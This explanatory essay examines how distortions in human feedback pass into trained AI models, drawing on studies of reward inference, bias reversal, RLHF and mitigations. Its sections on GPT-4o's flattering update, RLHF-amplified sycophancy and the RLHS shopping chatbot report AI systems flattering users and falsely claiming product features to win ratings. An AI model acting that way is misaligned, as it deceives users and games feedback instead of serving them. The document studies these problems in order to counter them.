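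The car needs data on how people ordinarily drive so that it can predict what the driver behind will do. But it shouldn't necessarily imitate ordinary driving, which includes speeding and looking at phones. The best rule could also change over time. If many self-driving cars stopped at yellow lights, other drivers might learn to expect this, and stopping could become the safer choice.

The choices people make while training an AI may be better evidence of how they want it to behave than the choices they make otherwise. Someone who drives with extra care while training a self-driving car may be expressing a reasonable wish for such cars to be safer than human drivers. An AI that has to predict whether people will accept $2 out of $10 should learn from people who aren't trying to teach it, but one that is supposed to make offers people consider fair may learn more from those who refuse $2 because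 they are training it.

Trainers can still make choices that don't serve their own goals. The careful driver may want the car to be safe but forget about the driver behind. Trainers may also disagree about what an AI should learn. Treiman points out that fairness has a clear definition in the ultimatum game but not in many other situations. If some trainers want an assistant to be blunt and others want it to be gentle, their choices may reflect what they sincerely want the AI to be without giving the designer a single target.

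## When does a trained model inherit the distortion?

A model learns from the choices people record, whatever preference its designer wants to teach. If those choices shift, the trained model may copy or exaggerate the shift or, in some cases, reverse it. Which of these happens depends mainly on what engineers train the model to predict and how they use its predictions.

### More data and a steady shift

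Suppose people value answer A slightly more than answer B, with a true reward gap of 0.4. Under the standard choice model with b = 1, the share who pick A is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) ≈ 59.9%

Now suppose that something about the setting makes A less attractive to raters by 0.8. Perhaps A is blunt, and raters who know that an AI is learning don't want it to learn bluntness. The share becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4 − 0.8))) ≈ 40.1%

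Engineers who don't know about the shift will fit a gap of −0.4, and the reward model will rank B above A.

| Number of labels | Expected share choosing A | Standard error of the share | Fitted gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.1% | 4.9 points | −0.40 ± 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 40.1% | 0.49 points | −0.40 ± 0.04 |

With 100 labels, the margin of error around the fitted gap almost reaches zero, so a careful engineer might suspect a tie. With 10,000, the fitted gap is about 20 standard errors below zero, and anyone looking at the data would be confident that people prefer B. The extra labels make the margin ten times smaller but do not reduce the error of 0.8.

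Random mistakes do some lasting damage too. If raters hit the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, they will choose A 57.9% of the time. A will stay ahead, but the fitted gap will settle at 0.32 instead of 0.4, however many labels the engineers collect.

A steady shift reverses the order only if it opposes the true gap and is larger than that gap, so close comparisons are most at risk. If the true gap were 2, the same shift of −0.8 would lower A's share from 88% to 77%, and A would still win.

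The shift may also affect only some raters. If half the labels come from raters who have shifted and half from raters who haven't, 50% of the labels will favour A, and the reward model will give both answers the same score, although no rater is indifferent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a state of mind can distort the average in this way even when raters never affect each other, if it stays unusually common for a long time.

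Some shifts cancel out because raters' choices depend only on the gap in value between the two answers. If cheerful raters value both answers 0.8 more than usual, the gap is still 0.4, and 59.9% still choose A. Likewise, a dislike of bluntness has no effect on a comparison between two equally blunt answers.

This protection disappears when people score answers one at a time, because a generous rater's 80 may be compared with a strict rater's 60. It also fails when one of the options is to refuse. If ultimatum game players become less willing to accept any offer, only accepting loses value, so the gap between accepting and refusing changes.

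### When the assumed choice model is wrong

The engineers in this example went wrong because their choice model had no term for the shift. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) investigates how much damage such errors can do in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers rewards from demonstrations. The researchers measure the divergence between the assumed rule for people's choices and their real behaviour, which is zero if both give every action the same probability.

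In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed rule for how people behave ruins the result. Suppose an algorithm records one driver stopping 3.2174 metres before a line and treats this as evidence that the driver is cautious. Reckless drivers behave almost exactly as the rule predicts, except that they are enormously more likely to stop within a tiny distance of 3.2174 metres. That range is so narrow that this hardly affects where reckless drivers stop overall, so the rule is nearly right. But the only recorded stop falls within that range, so it probably came from a reckless driver.

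Hong and colleagues prove that they can construct a person like this for any set of recorded actions, however small the permitted error in the rule. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, because the quirk would have to occur at exactly the points in the data. The proof covers continuous actions such as braking, but not a rater's choice between two answers.

The damage stays bounded if behaviour responds to rewards in a sensible way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never cause them to switch to vanilla. The formal condition is called strong log-concavity, and it includes a constant c, which is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

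expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

The example with answers A and B meets the condition if the gap must lie between −1 and 1. In that case c is about 0.12, the divergence is about 0.079, and the limit is about 1.3. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64, which is well within the limit even though the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order. The theorem therefore limits the size of the error but does not guarantee that the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

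Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about distant rewards. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. The error in the inferred rewards fell as the researchers moved the algorithm's assumptions closer to a model of how the players really flew.

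This is encouraging, but the task was simple. The only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. The researchers also assumed that the correct rule would identify a single set of rewards, which avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised in their poker example.

Knowing what kind of mistakes people make may matter more than how serious those mistakes are. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming the standard choice model harmed reward inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a more distant one. An algorithm that assumes the person considered both infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

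### Predicting decisions and predicting outcomes

A model can also learn the opposite of the bias in its data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) explains this with police searches. Only a search reveals whether someone is carrying contraband, and officers decide whom to search partly based on behaviour they don't record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in each of two groups look nervous and half look calm. Those who look nervous have a 30% chance of carrying contraband, and those who look calm have a 10% chance. Officers search members of the first group only if they look nervous, but they are prejudiced against the second group and search everyone in it. Engineers then train a model whose inputs include each person's group but not whether they looked nervous.

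| What the model learns to predict | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether the person has contraband, counting everyone the officers didn't search as innocent | 15% | 20% |

The true rate is 20% in both groups. A model that learns from search results overestimates the first group's rate because it has data only on the nervous members. If the police then searched everyone with a predicted rate of at least 25%, they would search all of the first group and none of the second. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. They prove that, in their model, more prejudice against a group either lowers the risk that such an algorithm predicts for it or leaves it unchanged.

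A model inherits the officers' prejudice instead if it learns to predict their decisions, or if it treats people they didn't search as innocent. The reversal also depends on officers having information that the model lacks, and on accurate search results. If officers planted evidence on members of the second group, the results would reflect the prejudice.

Preference data resemble the officers' decisions. A reward model learns to predict which answer a rater picks, so if the setting changes the pick, the model learns that change too. Checking whether code passes a test is more like recording whether a search found anything, and the result doesn't depend on a rater's taste. But if people test only the code they already trust, a model trained on the results could still misjudge the rest.

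### Hurried choices and considered choices

The setting can change people's choices even if nobody mentions AI. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied whether algorithms inherit more bias from hurried choices than from considered ones.

In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly gave each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Hurried participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants.

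The researchers trained one algorithm on 70% of the hurried participants and another on 70% of the unhurried ones. Both then ranked films for the remaining participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment with 753 white men is harder to interpret. Hurried participants preferred own-group recommendations by 0.5 points and unhurried ones by 0.8, but neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after training on hurried choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones.

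Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which makes a faint pattern easier to detect. Ranking can then enlarge the pattern, because a film with a predicted chance of 18.1% always appears above one with 18.0%. This may explain why both algorithms were biased, but not why the one trained on hurried choices was more biased, since the hurried men were if anything slightly less biased. Random differences between the two sets of training data could be responsible.

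A larger experiment might settle the question. Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, registered one that would include 3,200 white men and give some of the hurried participants only one minute. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. They had 662 US users rate how much they wanted to see posts near the top of their News Feed. When users wanted two posts equally, the post from a friend of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers found no such difference in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, among the 436 users they checked. People report deciding more carefully whether to add a friend than whether to react to a post.

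In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference in News Feed was 1.11 places, and they again found no clear difference in friend suggestions. These results are consistent with algorithms inheriting bias from quick reactions, but they don't establish it, because the researchers could not inspect Facebook's algorithms, and News Feed and friend suggestions differ in many other ways.

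### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

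A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.7 points:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points:

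0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

The users' ratings are the same in both cases, but they reverse the outcome only when they have enough weight.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent the problem. The company had no test for flattery, and the results of its other automated tests generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, which included the same kind of thumbs ratings that the company had added to the training. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will pass a test based on their ratings.

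OpenAI's account establishes that the company trained on user ratings and that the resulting model was unusually flattering. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings helped cause the flattery, but the update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Neither of the company's statements compares versions trained with and without the ratings.

The episode is also weak evidence about the awareness effect, because OpenAI does not suggest that people pressed the buttons to teach the model to flatter. They may simply have enjoyed the answers. If so, their ratings reflected their baseline preferences, and the distortion came from treating momentary approval as a measure of a good answer.

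### How much flattery comes from preference data?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a small bias among raters can become a larger one in the trained model. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a language model does this in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correction. In the idealised version of RLHF that the paper studies, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities. The number β is larger when engineers optimise harder.

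With the same raters and reward model, the model agrees with the user 41% of the time when β = 1 and 76% of the time when β = 4.

Counting how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough to predict whether training will make a model agree more. Suppose an agreeing answer beats a correction by 60 to 40 in nine pairings out of ten, but loses by 99 to 1 in the tenth because it is dangerous. Agreeing answers win most comparisons, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower, because the large loss in the tenth pairing outweighs the small gains in the other nine. Very light optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimisation would make it more common, because the model could avoid the dangerous answers and still give the mildly flattering ones.

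Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

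This experiment shows that reward models can push language models in either direction, but not how much of the preference for agreement came from human raters. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the question. Users who press a thumbs-up button rate answers to their own questions, but nobody in the study tested the idea.

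In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people more directly. They rewrote answers to increase one quality at a time, such as length, technical jargon or flattery, then collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each quality. Across the five qualities they studied, the amount of a quality had a mildly negative correlation with human preference (−0.12) but a positive correlation with the reward models' preference (0.36).

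The data used to train these reward models contained some of the same patterns in a weaker form. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn such patterns as shortcuts and rely on them too much.

Flattery was an exception. The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. But general-purpose AI models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore increase flattery, at least with the judges in this study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

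Preference data may also have received too much blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. It measured whether each version abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and gave overly accommodating personal advice.

Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training increased the score in four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came in a later stage that used verifiable rewards.

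Yang and colleagues attribute much of the flattery to instruction tuning. The three models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in that stage as in preference training. The researchers also measured how strongly each training dataset produced a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly came from instruction tuning.

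These findings don't rule out the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. Their formula predicts little change when a model already agrees nearly all the time, because there are few corrections to replace. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers also produced the sycophancy pattern more strongly on average than the rejected ones.

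Human preferences could also have entered earlier and indirectly, because other companies' AI models wrote a sizable part of the instruction-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. Their three models are also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may have acquired their flattery differently.

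### A small bias that returns to people

A model can exaggerate a bias even without a separate reward model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias occurred in the first block of trials, and it shrank with practice.

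The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on all 5,000 judgments, including the early ones. The model classified 65% of new sets as more sad. When they trained it on the correct labels instead, its bias was only 1%, so the exaggeration came from the human judgments, not the faces.

To find out why, Glickman and Sharot created two artificial sets of labels. In both, 53% of the labels were "more sad", but one set was otherwise accurate and the other was otherwise random. The model trained on the accurate labels had a bias of 3%, the same as its data. The model trained on the random labels classified every set as more sad.

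When labels are random, the faces don't help to predict them, so a model that must choose one answer does best by always giving the more common label, which is right 53% of the time. Random error and systematic distortion can therefore make each other worse. A model that reported its uncertainty could avoid exaggerating the bias by giving each set a 53% chance of being labelled "more sad". But engineers usually want a model to choose an answer, and hard optimisation against a reward model has a similar effect, since even a small advantage in score can decide which answer the model gives.

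Glickman and Sharot next had new participants judge faces alongside the biased model. After each judgment, participants saw the model's answer and could change their own. Before working with the model, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their first answer on each trial, given before they saw the model's, gradually became more biased, reaching 61% "more sad" in the last block.

Other participants saw answers from people instead of the model, and their bias did not grow. The people who gave those answers had learned from the original judgments, but had answered "more sad" only 55% of the time, compared with the model's 65%. Participants who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person also became more biased, though less than those who knew the answers came from an AI. Both the strength of the model's bias and people's attitudes to AI seem to have mattered.

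Such changes can persist after people stop using the AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes a simulated medical task in which people worked with an AI that was usually right but always wrong about one type of image. When they later did the task alone, they kept making the AI's errors.

If such people then rated answers for the next model, they would pass on the previous model's bias as their own judgment. Their baseline preference would already have shifted, so comparing raters who knew about AI training with raters who didn't would not reveal the problem. This last step is an inference, because Glickman and Sharot's face experiment did not use the new participants' answers to train another model.

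### Has the awareness effect reached a deployed model?

None of the works discussed here traces the awareness effect into a deployed model. In their 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues measured people's choices but described no trained AI. Klockmann and colleagues trained an algorithm but had no group of participants who were unaware of it. The studies of flattery trace preferences into models but don't show that raters changed their answers because of the training.

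Even a real change in people's choices might not alter what a trained AI does. The earlier example of an AI that proposes how to divide $10 shows why. Offering $4 earned it $5.70 on average, so offering $2 earns more as long as people accept it more than about 71% of the time:

5.70 / 8 ≈ 0.71

If knowing that they were training an AI lowered people's acceptance of $2 offers from 80% to 75%, the AI would still offer $2, and the people who refused money to teach it fairness would not have changed its behaviour. But an AI that learned to accept or reject offers as often as people do would reproduce the full five-point drop.

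Researchers could test both whether the distortion occurs and whether trained models inherit it by asking two randomly assigned groups of raters to judge the same pairs of answers, and telling only one group that an AI will learn from them. They would then train a reward model and a language model on each group's choices and compare the results. They would need to repeat the training several times for each group, because models can differ by chance even when they learn from identical data.

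## What can designers do about distorted feedback?

A company that suspects its raters' choices have shifted can measure the shift, ask for feedback differently, change how the model learns from the answers, or rely less on people. Each approach helps with only some distortions.

### Estimating the awareness effect

To measure the awareness effect among its raters, a company can use the two-group comparison that Treiman and colleagues used in the ultimatum game.

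Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 raters each compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and that the company tells a random half of them about the training. Of the 200 who know nothing about the training, 116 choose the blunt answer (58%). Of the 200 who know, 92 choose it (46%). The estimated awareness effect and its standard error are

0.46 − 0.58 = −0.12

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.05

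The true effect therefore probably lies between −22 and −2 percentage points. The company can be fairly sure that knowing about the training makes people less likely to choose the blunt answer, but not how much less likely. Under the standard choice model, the reward gap falls by 0.48, from 0.32 to −0.16, so the blunt answer goes from having the higher reward to having the lower one.

Engineers could build this shift into the choice model:

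P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + s × t)))

Here A is the blunt answer, t is 1 for raters who know about the training and 0 for the others, and s is the shift. The engineers estimate s together with the rewards during training, then leave it out when they score new answers. A small group of uninformed raters could then correct a much larger dataset from informed raters.

The correction assumes the same shift in every comparison of a blunt answer with a gentle one. If informed raters favour bluntness in code reviews and gentleness in medical advice, a single s could be near zero even though both sets of choices are distorted. The company would need a separate s for each kind of comparison, and many more raters.

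Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3 percentage points, each group needs about 4,400 independent judgments. Judgments by the same rater aren't independent. If each rater gives 50 judgments and these have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 5.9 (1 + 49 × 0.1), to about 26,000 judgments from more than 500 raters per group.

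Professional raters hired to compare chatbot answers will probably guess what the answers are for, so the test would only measure the effect of reminding them. The company should recruit people who have never trained an AI and ask them afterwards what they thought the purpose was.

Designers who can estimate the shift precisely still have to decide whether to remove it. According to WashU, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool thinks some may have rejected unfair offers out of a natural tendency, without considering the future. A company has more reason to keep the shift if raters still endorse it after seeing both sets of results.

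### Repeated items and missing records

Repeating some items can reveal raters who have no stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset, because checking everything would cost too much. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per comparison, repeating 5% of 100,000 comparisons would cost a company roughly $5,000 to $50,000 extra.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that engineers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, reword questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair tasks that confuse people. Screening raters in advance is unlikely to work, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the data produces a better reward model.

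Many existing datasets can't support such checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available data often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually lack records of breaks, workload and what the rater had read beforehand. Companies often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this will miss a shift that raters share. If a whole team rates reassuring answers more highly after a week of distressing material, its members may agree as much as before.

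### Hiding the purpose and asking for consent

The cleanest control group consists of people who don't know about the training, but training an AI on their answers would mean using data without informed consent. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw their data if they had enough information and a real choice. Participants said they lacked ways to refuse AI training without leaving a platform. One knew that their volunteer work for an online community was training language models but could not stop it.

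Asking for consent can distort the data too, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Treiman and colleagues list this selection effect among three ways in which a consent process could alter training data. Suppose 60% of users agree to the training and 70% of them prefer answer A, while only 40% of those who refuse prefer it. The true share for all users is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

but the company records 70%. Randomly varying the notice among people who have already agreed would not reveal the missing 12 points. The company would have to count refusals and, with permission, ask some of those who refuse a few questions for research only.

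A company can run the two-group test honestly by asking everyone to take part in a study of how people judge answers, leaving the control group's judgments out of all training, and explaining the comparison at the end. It withholds the study's hypothesis until then, but doesn't take training data from anyone without permission. The drawback is that it can't use a few hundred sets of judgments for training.

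For the main dataset, the conflict between informing people and preserving their ordinary behaviour is harder to avoid. In the 2026 study, asking for consent changed behaviour little unless people read the details. A company could therefore preserve ordinary behaviour by writing a notice that everyone ignores, but such consent would mean very little. A better approach is to give clear notice and estimate its effect with a separate control group.

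### Changing what raters see, learn and answer

Designers can also try to make people's choices match the choice model. This matters most when people judge a sequence of actions, such as a stretch of driving, because there is more than one way to define the value of a sequence.

The *partial-return model* assumes that people compare clips by the total reward collected in each. The *regret model* assumes that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two cars. One is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the car about to crash, because only the other has lost any points so far, while the regret model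 predicts that they will prefer the car that escaped.

A simplified delivery game shows how to calculate both. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point once, and reaching the destination adds 50. The van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible score is 44. On Path A, the van makes three moves towards the destination. On Path B, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins.

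| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | −3 | −1 |
| Best possible points from there | 47 | 41 |
| Best possible final score | 44 | 40 |
| Regret (44 minus the best possible final score) | 0 | 4 |

With b set to 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will prefer B, and the regret model predicts that 98% will prefer A. If most people chose A, engineers who assumed partial return might conclude that coins are bad.

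In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to bring people's choices closer to a given preference model. Participants first learned the point values in a similar delivery game, so the researchers knew the true rewards. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed either each path's points so far or its regret. The researchers did not tell anyone to use these figures. In another, with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it to choose between paths. The last experiment had nine people per group and changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects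 better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of choices each rule predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule in one game, then tested people in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
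| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity worked well, but a real company can't do this because it would need to know the rewards it is trying to learn. Teaching is more practical, but the trained groups also answered a question that named their rule, such as which path had the highest score so far. Some of the effect attributed to teaching may therefore come from the question's wording.

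The regret rule did not carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect that learning it was too tiring. Participants who learned it reported more difficulty focusing than those who learned partial return, but the averages were 2.4 and 1.2 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult", so tiredness is a weak explanation. There was also less room to improve, because the control group already followed regret fairly closely.

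Rewording the question took almost no effort, but its effect was hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle had ended up. People's choices did not match the intended rule significantly better, but they did match the regret model better.

In most of these experiments, algorithms that learned from the influenced choices more often drove nearly perfectly than those that learned from the control group's choices. The main exception was the group taught partial return in the original game. The researchers attribute this exception to a shortage of pairs in which one path reached an end point early. When they added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers, performance improved.

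The evidence comes from small groups, and the statistical tests counted each choice separately, although many came from the same person. The researchers also replaced participants who failed comprehension or attention checks. In the teaching experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. The final groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

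### Do trained raters still express a preference?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. In the delivery game, they could compare the result with known rewards. Outside the laboratory, a better match between the preferences people express and the model could mean only that people are following instructions.

The paper's survey supports this worry. It asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 4.2 for people taught to judge by partial return and 6.3 for those taught to judge by regret. The partial-return group followed a rule they only half accepted, so their choices partly reflected the designer's judgment.

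Changing the preference model to suit people is often the better option. The control groups' choices matched regret better than partial return in all three main experiments, as Knox and colleagues found in 2022. They also prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover rewards that lead to the same best behaviour as the true rewards, whereas choices based on partial return sometimes aren't. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which they are less likely to do when they lack expertise.

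Clearer questions can still help if they explain what designers are asking without telling raters which answer to give. A rater who doesn't know whether "better" refers to luck or judgment can't answer consistently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers about both. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket is usually a poor decision, and a system could learn something from each answer.

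For chat assistants, the choice between these two models makes little difference as long as raters judge single answers, but it will matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. A different change of wording may be more relevant to the awareness effect. A company could ask some informed raters which answer they would want for themselves and others which answer an AI should learn to give. Comparing both groups with uninformed raters would show whether the wording of the question can bring informed raters back to their baseline preferences.

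### Asking after the consequences

Raters often judge advice before they know whether it worked, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the likely consequences before asking for feedback. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A second AI model then simulates the outcome, and the customer, or an AI playing the customer, sees it before rating the conversation.

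The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A chatbot can't improve its rating by claiming that a television has a feature if the simulation then shows that the feature is missing.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. In the shopping task, a customer needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the full product details. Customers scored −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. If the product had the feature, they scored the lowest available price divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

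When the feedback came before the outcome, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual scores fell. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the shopping chatbots, with half using each version.

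| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that relied on ratings at the end of a chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

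The study is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but all the feedback used for training came from an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B. The 200 people only tested the finished chatbots. We don't yet know whether human raters who see simulated outcomes would provide equally useful training data.

Hindsight also works best when the outcome is clear. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, but the effects of advice about a career or a marriage may take years and depend partly on luck. A rater who sees one bad simulated outcome may rate sensible advice poorly. Showing several possible outcomes would reduce this problem but take longer. Hindsight doesn't stop people from teaching on purpose either, because someone who knows how the purchase turned out can still exaggerate their rating to influence the AI.

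### Giving suspect choices less weight

Engineers can leave the rating task alone and change how the reward model learns from it. The method proposed by Horter and colleagues gives each comparison its own rationality parameter. An AI judge estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the engineers calculate

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. If θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 has b = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has b = 0.02.

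Suppose that 75 of 100 raters give the wrong answer to the Linda puzzle and 25 give the right one. With b fixed at 1, the reward model scores the right answer 1.1 points below the wrong one. If the judge assigns D = 0.9 to the wrong choices and D = 0.1 to the right ones, the best fit puts the right answer about 3.6 points ahead, because each right choice now counts for much more than each wrong one. If all 100 raters had chosen the wrong answer, reducing b could not have put the right one ahead.

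Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect past coin tosses to affect the next one. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, and did not collect choices from real people.

On the larger set, a language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.8% after ordinary training on the simulated choices, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted b. When the biased answer won five times out of six, the model trained with the adjusted b still gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time. The method had no statistically significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness. On the smaller set, the model gave the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time with the adjusted b and about 9% to 10% after ordinary training,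 but that test had only 21 questions.

The method's success depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge when it was consistently wrong. The method therefore helps most where an AI can already recognise the right answer. In those cases, a company might do equally well by training on the judge's own choices, but the main comparisons covered only fixed and random values of b.

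An AI judge is unlikely to detect the awareness effect. A rater who picks the gentle answer because they like it leaves the same record as one who picks it to teach the AI. The company needs a control group to tell the two apart.

### Who decides what counts as bias?

Unlike the Linda puzzle, many rating tasks have no provably right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI overrules what people say they prefer, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

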